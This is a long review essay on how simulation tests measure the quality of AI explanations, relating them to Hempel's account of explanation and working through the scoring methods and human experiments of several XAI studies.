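Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, denies that a list of weights is a D-N explanation. Hempel required laws to be general and excluded statements that only combine finitely many particular facts, and Páez sees a list of weights as such a statement. This objection is serious but not conclusive, since Páez also compares a trained model to a law of nature on the ground that it covers infinitely many possible inputs. He further argues that nobody can verify the weights, because many different settings would perform equally well. This argument is less convincing, because anyone who has the trained network can read its weights, even if the training data do not single out one setting.

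Human limits, such as memory, also affect the score. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants studied 16 examples and could not look back at them while predicting, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. An explanation that people forget may be a poor one for their purposes, but forgetting it doesn't change what its premises imply.

Researchers can check the reader separately by supplying an explanation they know is right. Mills and colleagues did this with their machine predictor and found that its predictions improved, which makes it harder to blame a later failure on the predictor. Another approach removes the reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, recommend a method called Compact Proofs, in which researchers turn an explanation into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for the model on its task. A better explanation gives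 a higher guaranteed minimum, a shorter proof, or both. This method is closer to Hempel's idea because the result depends on what the explanation implies. However, the guarantee covers the model's overall accuracy, not each output, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that nobody knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

### One output and many inputs

According to Hempel's thesis, an adequate explanation could have been used to predict the event it explains. Simulation tests usually have people predict the model's output on other inputs instead, because many explanations reveal the output being explained. LIME, for example, displays its estimate of that output, so a reader could just copy it. An explanation can help with other inputs only if it also applies to them.

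A D-N explanation always makes some general claim, since it includes a law. Torricelli could extend his explanation from water to mercury because his laws held for both. But the law may not cover the cases in the test. If the bank's model refuses everyone with more than three late payments, this rule explains why it refused an applicant with five. The explanation also satisfies the first sub-thesis, because anyone who knew the rule and the applicant's record could have predicted the refusal. But it doesn't help predict the decision on an applicant with no late payments.

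In an example from Hase and Bansal, a model had classified the film review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Participants had to predict its output after a program changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid". The model's output changed to negative.

Anchor's rule was that reviews like this one would very probably be positive if they contained "bittersweet". The changed review does not contain the word, so the rule doesn't apply to it. LIME's explanation had a starting score of 0.91 and gave five words, including the three that changed, weights smaller than 0.04. Losing those three words would therefore shift the score by less than 0.12, so a reader would expect the review to remain positive. But LIME had no weights for the new words, and "devoid" may have mattered most. A wrong prediction here suggests that LIME's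 explanation was misleading, whereas with Anchor it shows only that the rule was narrow. Hase and Bansal conclude that better methods must distinguish what is sufficient for an output from what is necessary.

A defender of simulation tests could reply that an explanation that makes no general claim is hardly an explanation, and Hempel would agree. Páez similarly complains that feature attributions for a single input identify which features mattered but not why. The reply is fair when researchers present an attribution as an explanation of the whole model, but less fair when the attribution is only meant to tell a rejected applicant what counted against her.

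Even a general claim may not be enough to predict a model's answer without further facts. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, take an example from earlier work. A language model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and explains that the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. The predictor must then say whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation gives the method, comparing weights, but the predictor also needs the weight the model will use for the bill. Similarly, Torricelli needed the density of mercury, which was not part of his explanation of the pump. A wrong prediction about the dollar bill is therefore weak evidence against the explanation. To avoid such cases, Mayne and colleagues change at most two features of the original input.

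### What the reader already knows

The simulatability gain from an explanation depends on who reads it, whereas the adequacy of a D-N explanation does not. Suppose a loan officer who has worked with the bank's model for years can predict 90 per cent of its decisions unaided and 92 per cent with an explanation. The same explanation takes a newcomer from 55 to 85 per cent, a gain of 30 points compared with the officer's 2.

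Mayne and colleagues allow for the officer's smaller room for improvement by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

This gives 0.2 for the officer and 0.67 for the newcomer, so the difference narrows but remains. The officer may have gained little because she already understood most of what the explanation contained, which does not make it a worse explanation.

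But a large gain can come from knowledge that has nothing to do with the model. Mills and colleagues imagine a test in which the questions are about calculus and the "explanations" are calculus lessons. If the task model usually answers correctly, the lessons will help people predict its answers, even if their writer knew nothing about the model. They avoid this in their benchmark by asking only questions without objectively correct answers. Hase and Bansal balanced the data so that a participant who always named the correct answer would match the model only half the time. These precautions cannot remove all relevant background knowledge, because a predictor may also know how similar models usually answer.

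### Prediction as the measure of faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues go beyond treating prediction as a sign of a good explanation and use the normalized gain to measure faithfulness. Their principle is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. A score of 1 means that the explanation is perfectly faithful, 0 means that it doesn't help, and a negative score means that it misleads. The principle is a version of the first sub-thesis, but taking a high score to mean that an explanation is faithful also requires the second.

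They argue that a self-explanation can play the same role in words as the simple model that LIME fits. But two different processes may give the same outputs. One program can add the whole numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time, while another calculates *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Their answers always agree, so someone who has read a description of one program's method can predict the other's results perfectly. The description would score 1 on a simulation test as an explanation of the other program, although that program never carries out the steps described.

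Mayne and colleagues concede that better prediction alone does not confirm that an explanation contains the model's true criteria, since any plausible explanation might help the predictor. They therefore replaced each self-explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The self-explanations helped more, but only by a few percentage points on the normalized scale. This is some evidence that self-explanations contain information that other models' explanations lack, but most of the gain in prediction did not depend on that information. The substitutes may also have been partly accurate, if the two models reached their answers in similar ways, and we cannot tell from the scores whether they did.

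A perfectly faithful explanation may also score below 1. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, and nobody can predict every answer. Mayne and colleagues estimate that, for one model, even a predictor who always knew its most likely answer would score 0.78. The same difficulty arose in the dispute over radioactive decay.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that current methods can measure the faithfulness of self-explanations at all. They mainly criticize tests that alter the input, for example by deleting the words an explanation cites, and check whether the output changes. They argue that these tests rest on three assumptions that fail for language models:

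- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.
- A model treats similar inputs similarly only if its reasoning on them is similar.
- Each part of the input contributes independently to the output.

Herrewijnen and colleagues do not discuss simulatability separately because they regard it as rooted in faithfulness and plausibility, but some of their objections apply to it. The two programs for adding numbers show that the same outputs can come from different processes. Someone who uses an explanation of one answer to predict the model's response to a changed input must also assume that the model will handle both inputs in the same way. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, removing a comma can change a language model's output, so a prediction may fail because of this instability even if the explanation is true. The assumption of independence matters less here,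 because people can follow an explanation in which features interact, such as "late payments count only when income is low".

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose also judging self-explanations by their actionability, meaning whether they help people make and act on informed decisions. But they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. If they are right, measuring actionability cannot replace tests of faithfulness, because people still need a way to detect unfaithful explanations.

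### Understanding as the ability to answer "what if?"

Páez avoids some of these problems by arguing that AI researchers should stop using the word "explanation" and aim for understanding instead. He draws on the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, who hold that people understand something if they can correctly infer what would have happened had things been different. On this view, making such inferences well is the criterion for understanding, not just a sign of it. A simplified model of a neural network can therefore provide understanding without being strictly true, as long as it is close enough for the user's purposes.

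This view deals well with the barometer. Someone who knows only that storms follow a falling reading will wrongly expect a storm when a person pumps air out of the barometer's chamber. A simulation test can expose the same weakness, but only if its inputs separate features that usually go together. For example, the rule that the bank refuses tenants would fail for tenants without debts, but if researchers draw their test cases from real applicants, few tenants will be free of debt and the rule will do well.

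Test designers therefore have to choose how far their inputs should depart from familiar ones. Mayne and colleagues take their changed inputs from real datasets to keep them realistic, which also preserves many of the usual correlations. Hase and Bansal's altered film reviews include sentences that no reviewer would write. They defend these sentences by saying that they want to assess all of the model's possible behaviour, which includes how it handles such inputs. Mills and colleagues use some phrases only in the test questions, because a predictor could otherwise succeed by interpolating between answers it has already seen.

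Páez also wants people to grasp how the parts of a system depend on one another. He objects that people who are told "a higher income would have changed the decision" learn how to change the output but not why it changes. He cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021). Rule-based explanations helped people identify the factor that decided a system's advice but did not help them predict its advice in new situations, so a prediction score alone would not have shown what they learned.

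His position contains a tension. If grasping a system involves more than a person's performance can show, prediction is again only a sign of understanding. Otherwise, a fair test must cover the other things people who understand a system can do, such as repairing it or getting a desired result from it.

### Predictions that separate rival explanations

In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) follow Douglas in holding that an explanation must make testable predictions available, though it need not itself be a prediction. They apply this standard to explanations that scientists develop with the help of AI, especially explanations of the world behind the data. For example, researchers might study which parts of medical images a model relies on and form a hypothesis about tumours. Boge and Mosig want them to test that hypothesis with new evidence, because one that fits the existing images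 may still lead to harmful treatments.

The evidence must also distinguish between rival explanations. When Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water, one possible explanation was a vital force in living matter. He ruled this out by showing that inanimate particles moved in the same way. Watching more pollen would not have tested the explanation against its rivals.

The same applies to the bank's model. Suppose it decides either by late payments or by debt. Most applicants with many late payments also have large debts, so both hypotheses predict the same decisions for them, and even a thousand correct predictions would not favour either. An applicant with many late payments and no debt is more informative. Suppose the hypotheses are equally likely beforehand, and the probability that the model refuses this applicant is 0.95 under the first and 0.05 under the second. A refusal then raises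 the probability of the late-payments hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.95.

Boge and Mosig use a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains a piece of evidence E:

explanatory power = [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

A hypothesis's power ranges from −1 to 1. For the refusal of the applicant without debt, the late-payments hypothesis has a power of (0.95 − 0.05)/(0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9. For applicants on whom the hypotheses agree, its power is 0. A simulation score that averages over all applicants may therefore be high for the wrong explanation if the test includes few cases on which rivals disagree. In Boge and Mosig's approach, a successful prediction is evidence of a certain strength, not proof. Such a prediction can support an explanation only against the rivals that someone has thought of.

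Ayonrinde and Jaburi also begin with rival explanations, theirs from mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. In one case, two research teams analysed the same task and proposed mechanisms that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a valid explanation to be about the model itself, refer to real entities inside it, make testable predictions, and trace a causal chain step by step. They treat success on new data, which they call fruitfulness, as one of several virtues that make one valid explanation better than another.

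Researchers might sort a model's inputs into groups and predict that the model will treat each new input like a typical member of its group. Some of these predictions might prove accurate when tested, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not count the grouping as a valid explanation because it identifies no causal mechanism. They therefore reject the second sub-thesis for much the same reason as critics who cite the barometer. Unlike Hempel, who required laws but not causes, they require causes and treat an appeal to general laws as an additional merit.

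They consider fruitfulness, simplicity and being "hard to vary" the three most important virtues for choosing between explanations. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would improve its balance of fit and simplicity. They acknowledge that virtues can conflict but give no rule for weighing them, so a researcher choosing between an explanation that predicts better and one that is simpler must still decide how much the difference in prediction matters.

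## How a simulation test is designed and scored

Hase and Bansal designed their two tests so that, as far as possible, only the explanations change between people's first and second predictions. Later researchers have borrowed much of the design.

### The forward test

Each participant first studies 16 inputs. For the bank's model, these would be loan applications, each with the correct decision and the model's decision but no explanation. The participant then predicts the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on the time available, without looking back at the examples. Next, they study the original 16 examples again, this time with explanations, and predict the model's outputs on the same new inputs again.

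Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the final round to the explanations. However, participants also had a second chance to study the examples and think about the test items, and either could help without any explanation. The study had no comparison group that studied the examples twice without explanations, which would have made it possible to measure this effect.

Scores can also improve because a group that scored unusually low by chance will tend to do better next time, whatever it reads in between. Hase and Bansal checked for this and found that the largest improvements came from groups whose first scores were above average or, in one case, about one percentage point from average. Bad luck in the first round therefore probably does not explain their main results.

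### The counterfactual test

The counterfactual test has no separate learning phase. In the first round, participants see an input, its correct answer, the model's output and a changed version of the input, and they predict the model's output for the changed version. In the second round, they see the same material plus an explanation of the model's output on the original input.

Participants in the counterfactual test can keep the explanation in front of them while they predict, whereas those in the forward test rely on memory. An explanation that is clear but hard to remember could therefore score well in the counterfactual test and badly in the forward test.

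### What the controls prevent

Explanations often reveal the model's output, so Hase and Bansal explain some inputs and test people on others. They name three earlier studies that tested people on the same inputs they explained, so a high score in those studies may only mean that people could find the answer in the explanation.

The round without explanations matters because people can learn a lot from examples alone. Someone who has seen 16 of the bank's decisions may notice that the model refused every applicant with more than three late payments. If researchers showed explained examples from the start and measured accuracy once, they could not tell whether people had learned from the explanations or from the decisions. According to Hase and Bansal, no earlier study had compared examples with explanations to the same examples without them.

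If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, a reader who predicts the true answer to every question will score 90 per cent. Hase and Bansal balance their items so that the model is right on half of them, and the same reader scores 50 per cent. For the counterfactual test, they choose the changed inputs so that the model's output stays the same half the time, and a reader who always answers "no change" also scores 50 per cent.

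Balancing a test between correct and incorrect model outputs gives it far more errors than people would meet in practice. Suppose a reader predicts 90 per cent of the model's outputs when the model is right and 40 per cent when it is wrong. The reader scores 65 per cent on the balanced test, but would be right about 85 per cent of the time in everyday use if the model is 90 per cent accurate. The balanced score is better for comparing explanations, but it does not estimate how often a user would predict the model correctly in practice.

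Hase and Bansal also require an answer to every item. Suppose the only explanation is the rule that the bank's model refuses applicants with more than three late payments, and 10 of the 100 test applicants meet this condition. A reader who may skip items can answer only those 10 and score 100 per cent. A reader who must answer all 100 will guess on the other 90 and score about 55 per cent if half the guesses are right. Without this requirement, the test would favour rules that cover very few cases.

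Everyone who works with the same kind of data gets the same items, and each participant gets the same items in both rounds, so a difference in scores cannot come from one set being easier. The estimates are less certain, however, because each new participant adds less information than one who worked on fresh items would. Hase and Bansal also gave every group the same number of explained examples but let people read at their own pace, so a long explanation may do better partly because people spend more time on it.

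### Accuracy, gain and normalized gain

Let N be the number of test items. For item i, let xᵢ be the input, ŷᵢ the task model's output and eᵢ the explanation available to the predictor. The expression 1[ŷᵢ | xᵢ, eᵢ] equals 1 if a predictor who has xᵢ and eᵢ names ŷᵢ correctly, and 0 otherwise. Simulation accuracy is the share of items that the predictor gets right:

Acc(with) = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷᵢ | xᵢ, eᵢ]

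Acc(without) is the same sum for a predictor who has no explanation. The simulatability gain is Acc(with) − Acc(without), and Mayne and colleagues normalize it by dividing by 1 − Acc(without). The two scores can give quite different impressions:

| Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Gain | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

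The explanations in the top row are four times as useful as those in the bottom row by the plain gain. They are only slightly better by the normalized gain, because they corrected 8 of every 30 wrong predictions while the others corrected 2 of every 10. The normalized gain is the fairer comparison when one task is much easier to predict than another.

The normalized gain is also less stable when the predictor already does well without explanations. Suppose the predictor gets 70 of 100 items right without explanations. Each additional correct answer with explanations then raises the normalized gain by about 0.03. If the predictor starts with 98 right, one more or one fewer correct answer changes the gain by 0.5. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that the score varies more as the baseline approaches 1, so they consider the choice of predictor and test items critical.

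The normalized gain also has a maximum of 1 but no fixed minimum. If explanations reduce accuracy from 0.70 to 0.50, the score is −0.67. If they reduce it from 0.90 to 0.70, the score is −2, although accuracy fell by the same amount. Negative scores show that explanations misled the predictor, but their sizes are a poor way to compare how badly.

Both scores depend on what the predictor sees without the explanation. In the main experiment by Mayne and colleagues, it sees the original question and the model's answer to it. They also tried a baseline in which it sees only the changed question. Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small language model, almost always gave the same one of two possible answers. A predictor can learn this pattern largely from a single answer, so the model's explanations added little to the usual baseline. The same model had the largest gain in its family over the baseline with only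 the changed question, because that gain also included what the predictor learned from the answer.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Researchers cannot always test people on items other than the explained ones. A model's explanation of its own answer may concern only one question, and researchers may want to know whether it helps people see why the model gave that answer, but the explanation will often give the answer away. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, studied explanations in ordinary language on two tasks: answering multiple-choice questions about everyday matters, and judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They estimate that even explanations written by people give away the answer about 85 per cent of the time on the first task and 97 per cent on the second.

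Hase and colleagues do not regard this as a fault, because an explanation can give away the answer and also provide a reason for it. For example, one question asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, with "exhaustion" among the options. A model explained its answer by saying that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. Hase and colleagues want to measure the value of the reason, so they need to account for the leak.

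They call an explanation leaking if a predictor who sees only the explanation, without the question, can name the model's output. Let kᵢ be 1 for such items and 0 for the rest, and let n₁ and n₀ be the number of items in each group. The score is:

LAS₁ = (1/n₁) Σ (1[ŷᵢ | xᵢ, eᵢ] − 1[ŷᵢ | xᵢ]), summed over items with kᵢ = 1

LAS₀ = (1/n₀) Σ (1[ŷᵢ | xᵢ, eᵢ] − 1[ŷᵢ | xᵢ]), summed over items with kᵢ = 0

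LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

The term 1[ŷᵢ | xᵢ] is 1 if the predictor is right when it sees only the input, and 0 otherwise. Each item therefore contributes 1 if the explanation turned a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if it made no difference. One item that scored −1 was a question about when people buy more products. The answer to be predicted was "economic boom", but the human-written explanation was only "being able to use", which was the text of another option.

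Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer, and that accuracy rises by 0.30 on those items and falls by 0.05 on the other 20. The raw gain is (80 × 0.30 − 20 × 0.05)/100 = 0.23, while the leakage-adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is ½(0.30 − 0.05) = 0.125. If only 50 explanations leaked, with the same effect in each group, the raw gain would fall to 0.125 and the adjusted score would stay the same. The adjustment therefore prevents a model from scoring higher just because more of its explanations leak.

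It still does not remove leakage from the score. In this example, the non-leaking explanations made predictions worse, so the positive result comes entirely from the leaking ones. Some of the 0.30 may come from useful reasons and some from readers copying the answer, and the formula cannot separate them. LAS₀ is more informative about the reasons, so researchers should report it alongside the average.

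But LAS₀ is often computed from few items. With 20 non-leaking items, one changed prediction moves the final score by 0.025, four times as much as a changed prediction among the 80 others. Hase and colleagues report wide margins of error when few explanations do not leak. Their definition also counts some non-leaking explanations as leaking, because a predictor who learns nothing from an explanation will still guess right about a third of the time when there are three options. To check whether using only two categories affects the scores, they sorted explanations into between 2 and 100 levels of leakage, using the predictor's estimated probability of the output. The scores typically changed by less than one percentage point.

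In these experiments, Hase and colleagues trained T5, a language model, to be the predictor, using the task model's outputs. During training they randomly hid either the input or the explanation, so that the same predictor could later make predictions from both or from only one. Without this step, it relied too heavily on the explanations and did worse than it should have when given only the input.

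Adjusting for leakage changed the results considerably. One model wrote its explanations from the input alone, without reference to its own answer. On the sentence task, the predictor matched about 94 per cent of that model's outputs when given the explanations. But the leakage-adjusted score was −15.8 percentage points, because the explanations that did not reveal the answer tended to mislead the predictor. Models that wrote explanations to fit a given answer scored higher on both tasks, and the best of them came close to the score of human explanations. These higher scores are a reason for caution, because an argument written to support an answer can help a reader predict that answer even if it played no part in producing it.

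To check the trained predictor, three of the researchers did the same task on 600 items. Their judgements of which explanations leaked agreed fairly well with the predictor's (a rank correlation of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their item-by-item scores agreed less well (0.29). The predictor sometimes went wrong on explanations that the researchers understood, and sometimes needed an explanation to get answers that they could guess from the question alone.

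Hase and colleagues also trained models to write explanations that raise the predictor's accuracy, and penalised them for leaking. On the multiple-choice task, one such model leaked in about 75 per cent of cases instead of 86. With the more reliable of their two training methods, most leakage-adjusted scores improved slightly, but only one of the four changes was statistically significant.

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, instead assume that some explanations cannot leak. They compare explanations that highlight single words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases in the input. They train one predictor on the task model's outputs with the highlights and another without them, then compare the predictors' F1 scores on new inputs. F1 penalizes a predictor both for giving an answer too often and for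 missing cases where it applies. The researchers highlight the same number of words for every type of explanation, so that phrases do not score higher simply by covering more text.

The predictor also sees highlights on the test inputs, and the choice of highlighted words may reveal the model's answer. If a method tends to highlight "not" whenever the model has answered "contradiction", a trained predictor can learn to infer the answer from the highlight, whether or not the model relied on that word. Sun and colleagues consider showing the highlights safe because they add nothing to the input. Hase and colleagues' leakage check, in which the predictor sees only the explanation, could show how often highlights reveal the answer.

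### Precision and generality

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, score a model's explanations of its own answers using only questions to which the explanation implies an answer. They call other questions unsimulatable. In their example, a language model says that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader should infer that the model will also say yes when asked whether penguins can fly.

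Let C* be the set of questions that remain. For each question x′ in C*, let h(x′) be the answer that the reader infers and o(x′) the model's actual answer. Precision is the share of these questions on which the two agree:

precision = (1/|C*|) Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)]

Suppose the questions are whether penguins, ostriches, sparrows, parrots and bats can fly. The explanation implies "yes" for the four birds and nothing for bats, so only the four bird questions count. If the model answers "no" for penguins and ostriches and "yes" for sparrows and parrots, precision is 2/4 = 0.5.

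A very narrow explanation could have perfect precision, which is the problem that forced answers were meant to solve. Chen and colleagues therefore add a second score, generality, which measures how different the remaining questions are from one another. If α(x′, x″) is the similarity of two questions, on a scale from 0 to 1:

generality = 1 − the average of α(x′, x″) over all pairs of different questions in C*

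One of the three similarity measures drops common words such as "can", then divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words they contain together. "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" share one word out of three, so their similarity is 1/3. Every pair among the four bird questions has the same similarity, so generality is 2/3.

This measure depends partly on wording. "Are ostriches capable of flight?" means the same as "Can ostriches fly?", but they share only one word out of four, so they score as more different than the questions about ostriches and penguins. Another of the three measures uses a language model to compare whole sentences, which should reduce the problem.

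Chen and colleagues found that readers disagreed about what counts as an implied answer. Some thought an explanation comparing the lifespans of monkeys and humans also covered a question about turtles and sharks, while others did not. The researchers therefore told readers to decide whether the explanation, together with the original question and answer, logically implies an answer to the new question. Readers could use common sense to fill gaps. For example, "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can, because pigs are omnivores, but "omnivores can eat meat" does not imply anything about whether pigs can use chopsticks.

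This instruction brings the test closer to Hempel's thesis, since readers report only what follows from the explanation. But it also produces some unfair failures. If the model wrongly classifies pigs as non-omnivores, its answer that they can't use chopsticks may be consistent with its explanation, but the test will still count that answer against the explanation. Chen and colleagues accept this problem because checking the model's knowledge for every question would take too long.

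Precision has no baseline for how many of the model's answers readers could have predicted without an explanation, which might be many because each question has only two possible answers. To check that precision can detect a bad explanation, Chen and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and made it justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent. This confirms that precision can detect explanations that support the wrong answer, but most real explanations have much smaller defects.

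### Choosing the changed inputs

The score on a counterfactual test depends heavily on which changed inputs the researchers choose. The simplest approach is to change one feature at a time. If the bank's model refuses an applicant but approves the same applicant with one fewer late payment, the late payment must have mattered, and a good explanation should have mentioned it.

But changing one feature at a time can miss how features combine. Suppose a model refuses loans only to people who have both a low income and late payments. It approves an applicant with a high income and no late payments, and it still approves if researchers lower the income or add late payments, but not both. Someone who read the false explanation "the model approves everyone" would predict both results correctly. Only changing both features would expose the error. Mayne and colleagues criticize most earlier tests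 for changing one concept at a time, because such tests cannot show whether an explanation captures these interactions.

For records about people, Hase and Bansal randomly change the values of one to three features. For film reviews, they replace up to five words, where possible with words of similar meaning or use. In both cases a program generates 10,000 variants of the input, and the researchers pick one at random from those that receive the output they need, so that half the test items change the model's output and half do not. This tests whether an explanation helps people predict the model's behaviour on any nearby input, including ones nobody would submit. Because of the even split, changes of output may be much more common in the test than among small edits in general.

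Chen and colleagues instead have language models write new questions that the explanation seems to cover. These questions test whether the explained model behaves as its explanation implies in cases where the explanation should apply. Readers could infer an answer to only about 59 per cent of the factual questions. Chen and colleagues compared this method with Polyjuice, a program that alters the original question without using the explanation. Polyjuice produced a similar share of usable questions, but they were much less varied.

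When the questions come from the explanation, each explanation has its own test. The narrow explanation "eagles can fly" will lead to questions about eagles, while the broader "all birds can fly" will lead to questions about penguins. Their precision scores come from tests of different difficulty, so a higher score does not show that an explanation describes the model better. Generality only partly corrects for this, because it measures how varied the questions are, not how hard they are.

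Mayne and colleagues pair real records that differ in at most two features, after grouping numbers into ranges, such as ages from 40 to 50. Using real records avoids impossible cases. When they edited breast cancer records one concept at a time, using a method by Matton and colleagues, some patients became medically inconsistent. Real pairs also allow two features to change together, and most are close enough that the original explanation should still be relevant.

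The approach is easiest to use with data in tables. For other material, such as free text, Mayne and colleagues have to use a language model to write the variants. The approach may also produce few questions about unusual cases, because an applicant with a rare combination of features may have no close neighbour in the data.

The result also depends on how far the changed inputs may differ from the original. Mayne and colleagues repeated their test for one model with records that differed in up to one, three and five features, and the normalized gain fell as the limit rose. They expected this, since an explanation of one decision should be most useful for similar cases. A score therefore applies only to the range of inputs tested, so two scores are comparable only if the researchers used similar ranges.

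## Forward simulation experiments with people

Between 2018 and 2021, several research groups tested whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs. The models estimated prices, classified texts or images, or chose from a fixed list of answers. Unlike today's language models, none of them wrote free text. Some were small enough that people could calculate the output by hand. In those experiments the explanation was the model itself, so an inaccurate explanation could not have caused a wrong prediction.

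### Working out the output by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested whether people could carry out a model's calculations themselves, which is simulatability in Lipton's sense. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who solved a simple addition problem and said they had tried their best. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression (which turns a weighted sum into a probability) and a small neural network. For the regression and the network, a worksheet broke the calculation into multiplications and additions, with blanks for the results. The data were artificial and the features had names like "a" and "b", so subject knowledge could not help.

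Participants first worked out whether the model would answer yes or no. They then saw the same input with one number changed and had to give the model's new answer. They could look at their earlier working but were given no blanks for a new calculation. A guess had a 50% chance of being right on each question.

| Model | Original input right | Changed input right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
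| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Each worksheet contained everything needed to derive the output, as a D-N argument should, yet four in ten participants got the network's first answer wrong. Slack and colleagues suspect that some participants did not understand the worksheets. Participants also took much longer on the network than on the other models, in some cases more than half an hour.

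Slack and colleagues measured how much work a model requires by counting the operations a computer performs to produce the output. At each branch of a decision tree, the computer looks up a value, compares it with a threshold and checks whether the path has ended. In their example, an input that passes through five branches takes 17 operations, and one with ten branches takes 32. People's accuracy on decision trees fell as the count rose. The other two types of model showed no clear trend, perhaps because their counts varied less. Slack and colleagues suggest that people struggle with models that need more than about 100 operations. But the only models that large in the experiment were neural networks, so the difficulty may have come from the type of model rather than its size.

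Slack and colleagues also describe earlier experiments by Lage and colleagues on decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. In six studies with 150 people each, people took longer to answer when the rules were more complex, but complexity was not significantly linked to accuracy. Perhaps they made up for the difficulty by taking longer. If so, a test that scores only accuracy would miss the extra time that a complicated explanation requires.

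Whether the 54 per cent for the network on changed inputs counts as better than guessing also depends on the statistical method. Researchers usually report a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as theirs if there were no real effect, and call the result significant if the p-value is below 0.05. Slack and colleagues considered 28 comparisons, enough that some were likely to fall below 0.05 by luck, so they multiplied every p-value by 28, which is the standard Bonferroni correction. The corrected value for the network was 0.78, and they concluded that people had not done detectably better than guessing. Without the correction it would have been about 0.03, and they could have reported that people did significantly better than guessing.

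### Simulating a model and spotting its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked whether people who can predict a model also use it better. They ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. Some had a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Half of each group saw the model's coefficients, and the other half saw only its prices. The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The researchers built the models so that their rounded prices matched on almost every apartment in the experiment, so only the presentation differed between groups.

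In the first experiment, people studied ten apartments along with the model's prices and the real ones. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed the model's price, saw it, and estimated what the apartment had sold for. People who saw the two coefficients predicted the model's price best, as the researchers had expected. People who saw all eight coefficients predicted it worst, even worse than those who saw none. The researchers had not planned to compare eight coefficients with none, but their second experiment gave the same result. The eight coefficients and an apartment's features together imply the model's price exactly, but seeing the coefficients did not help people predict it.

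Predicting the model well did not lead people to make better use of it. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done best to adopt its price. But those who saw the simple model with its coefficients followed it no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature model without them.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds the same amount for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it predicted far too high a price. People who saw the coefficients gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who did not. The researchers think that those without coefficients assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, and so expected it to predict a lower price than it did. This mistaken expectation may have given them a more sensible starting point for their own estimates.

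The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, produced the same pattern. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they heard about the model, and the researchers found no difference in how well the groups corrected its mistakes. The fourth dropped the step of guessing the model's price, and the difference returned, but it was no longer significant among people who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers concluded that the coefficients had probably overloaded people, who then overlooked the strange layout. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because the warning also asked people to take the layout into account, which could have changed their estimates even if they were not overloaded.

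The coefficients explain why the model gives a certain price, not why an apartment is worth that much. Someone who understands the model perfectly will predict the inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment, which is the correct answer in a simulation test. To notice the mistake, the person must also compare the price with what they know about apartments. In a pilot study, people who had seen the two coefficients gave their own price estimates closer to the model's, even before they saw its prediction. They had apparently begun to value apartments as the model does, which may make its mistakes harder to see.

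### Feedback without explanations

Most neural networks are too large for anyone to work through, so researchers offer people partial explanations. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues studied a network that answers questions about photographs by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. They showed each of 280 online workers 100 photographs, all with the same question, such as "What color is the umbrella?" The workers learned from the first 50 and were tested on the other 50. Some had to predict whether the network would answer correctly, and others its exact answer.

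Workers who saw after each of their first 50 guesses whether they had been right did much better than workers who received no feedback. They predicted whether the model would be correct about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent, and predicted its exact answer 51 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent. Part of the gain on exact answers came from learning which answers the model favoured, such as "no" when asked whether it was raining. But always naming the model's most common answer to the question would have scored only 31 per cent, so workers must have learned more than that. They could notice, for example, that the model counted people badly and named the dominant colour in a picture when asked about the colour of a small object.

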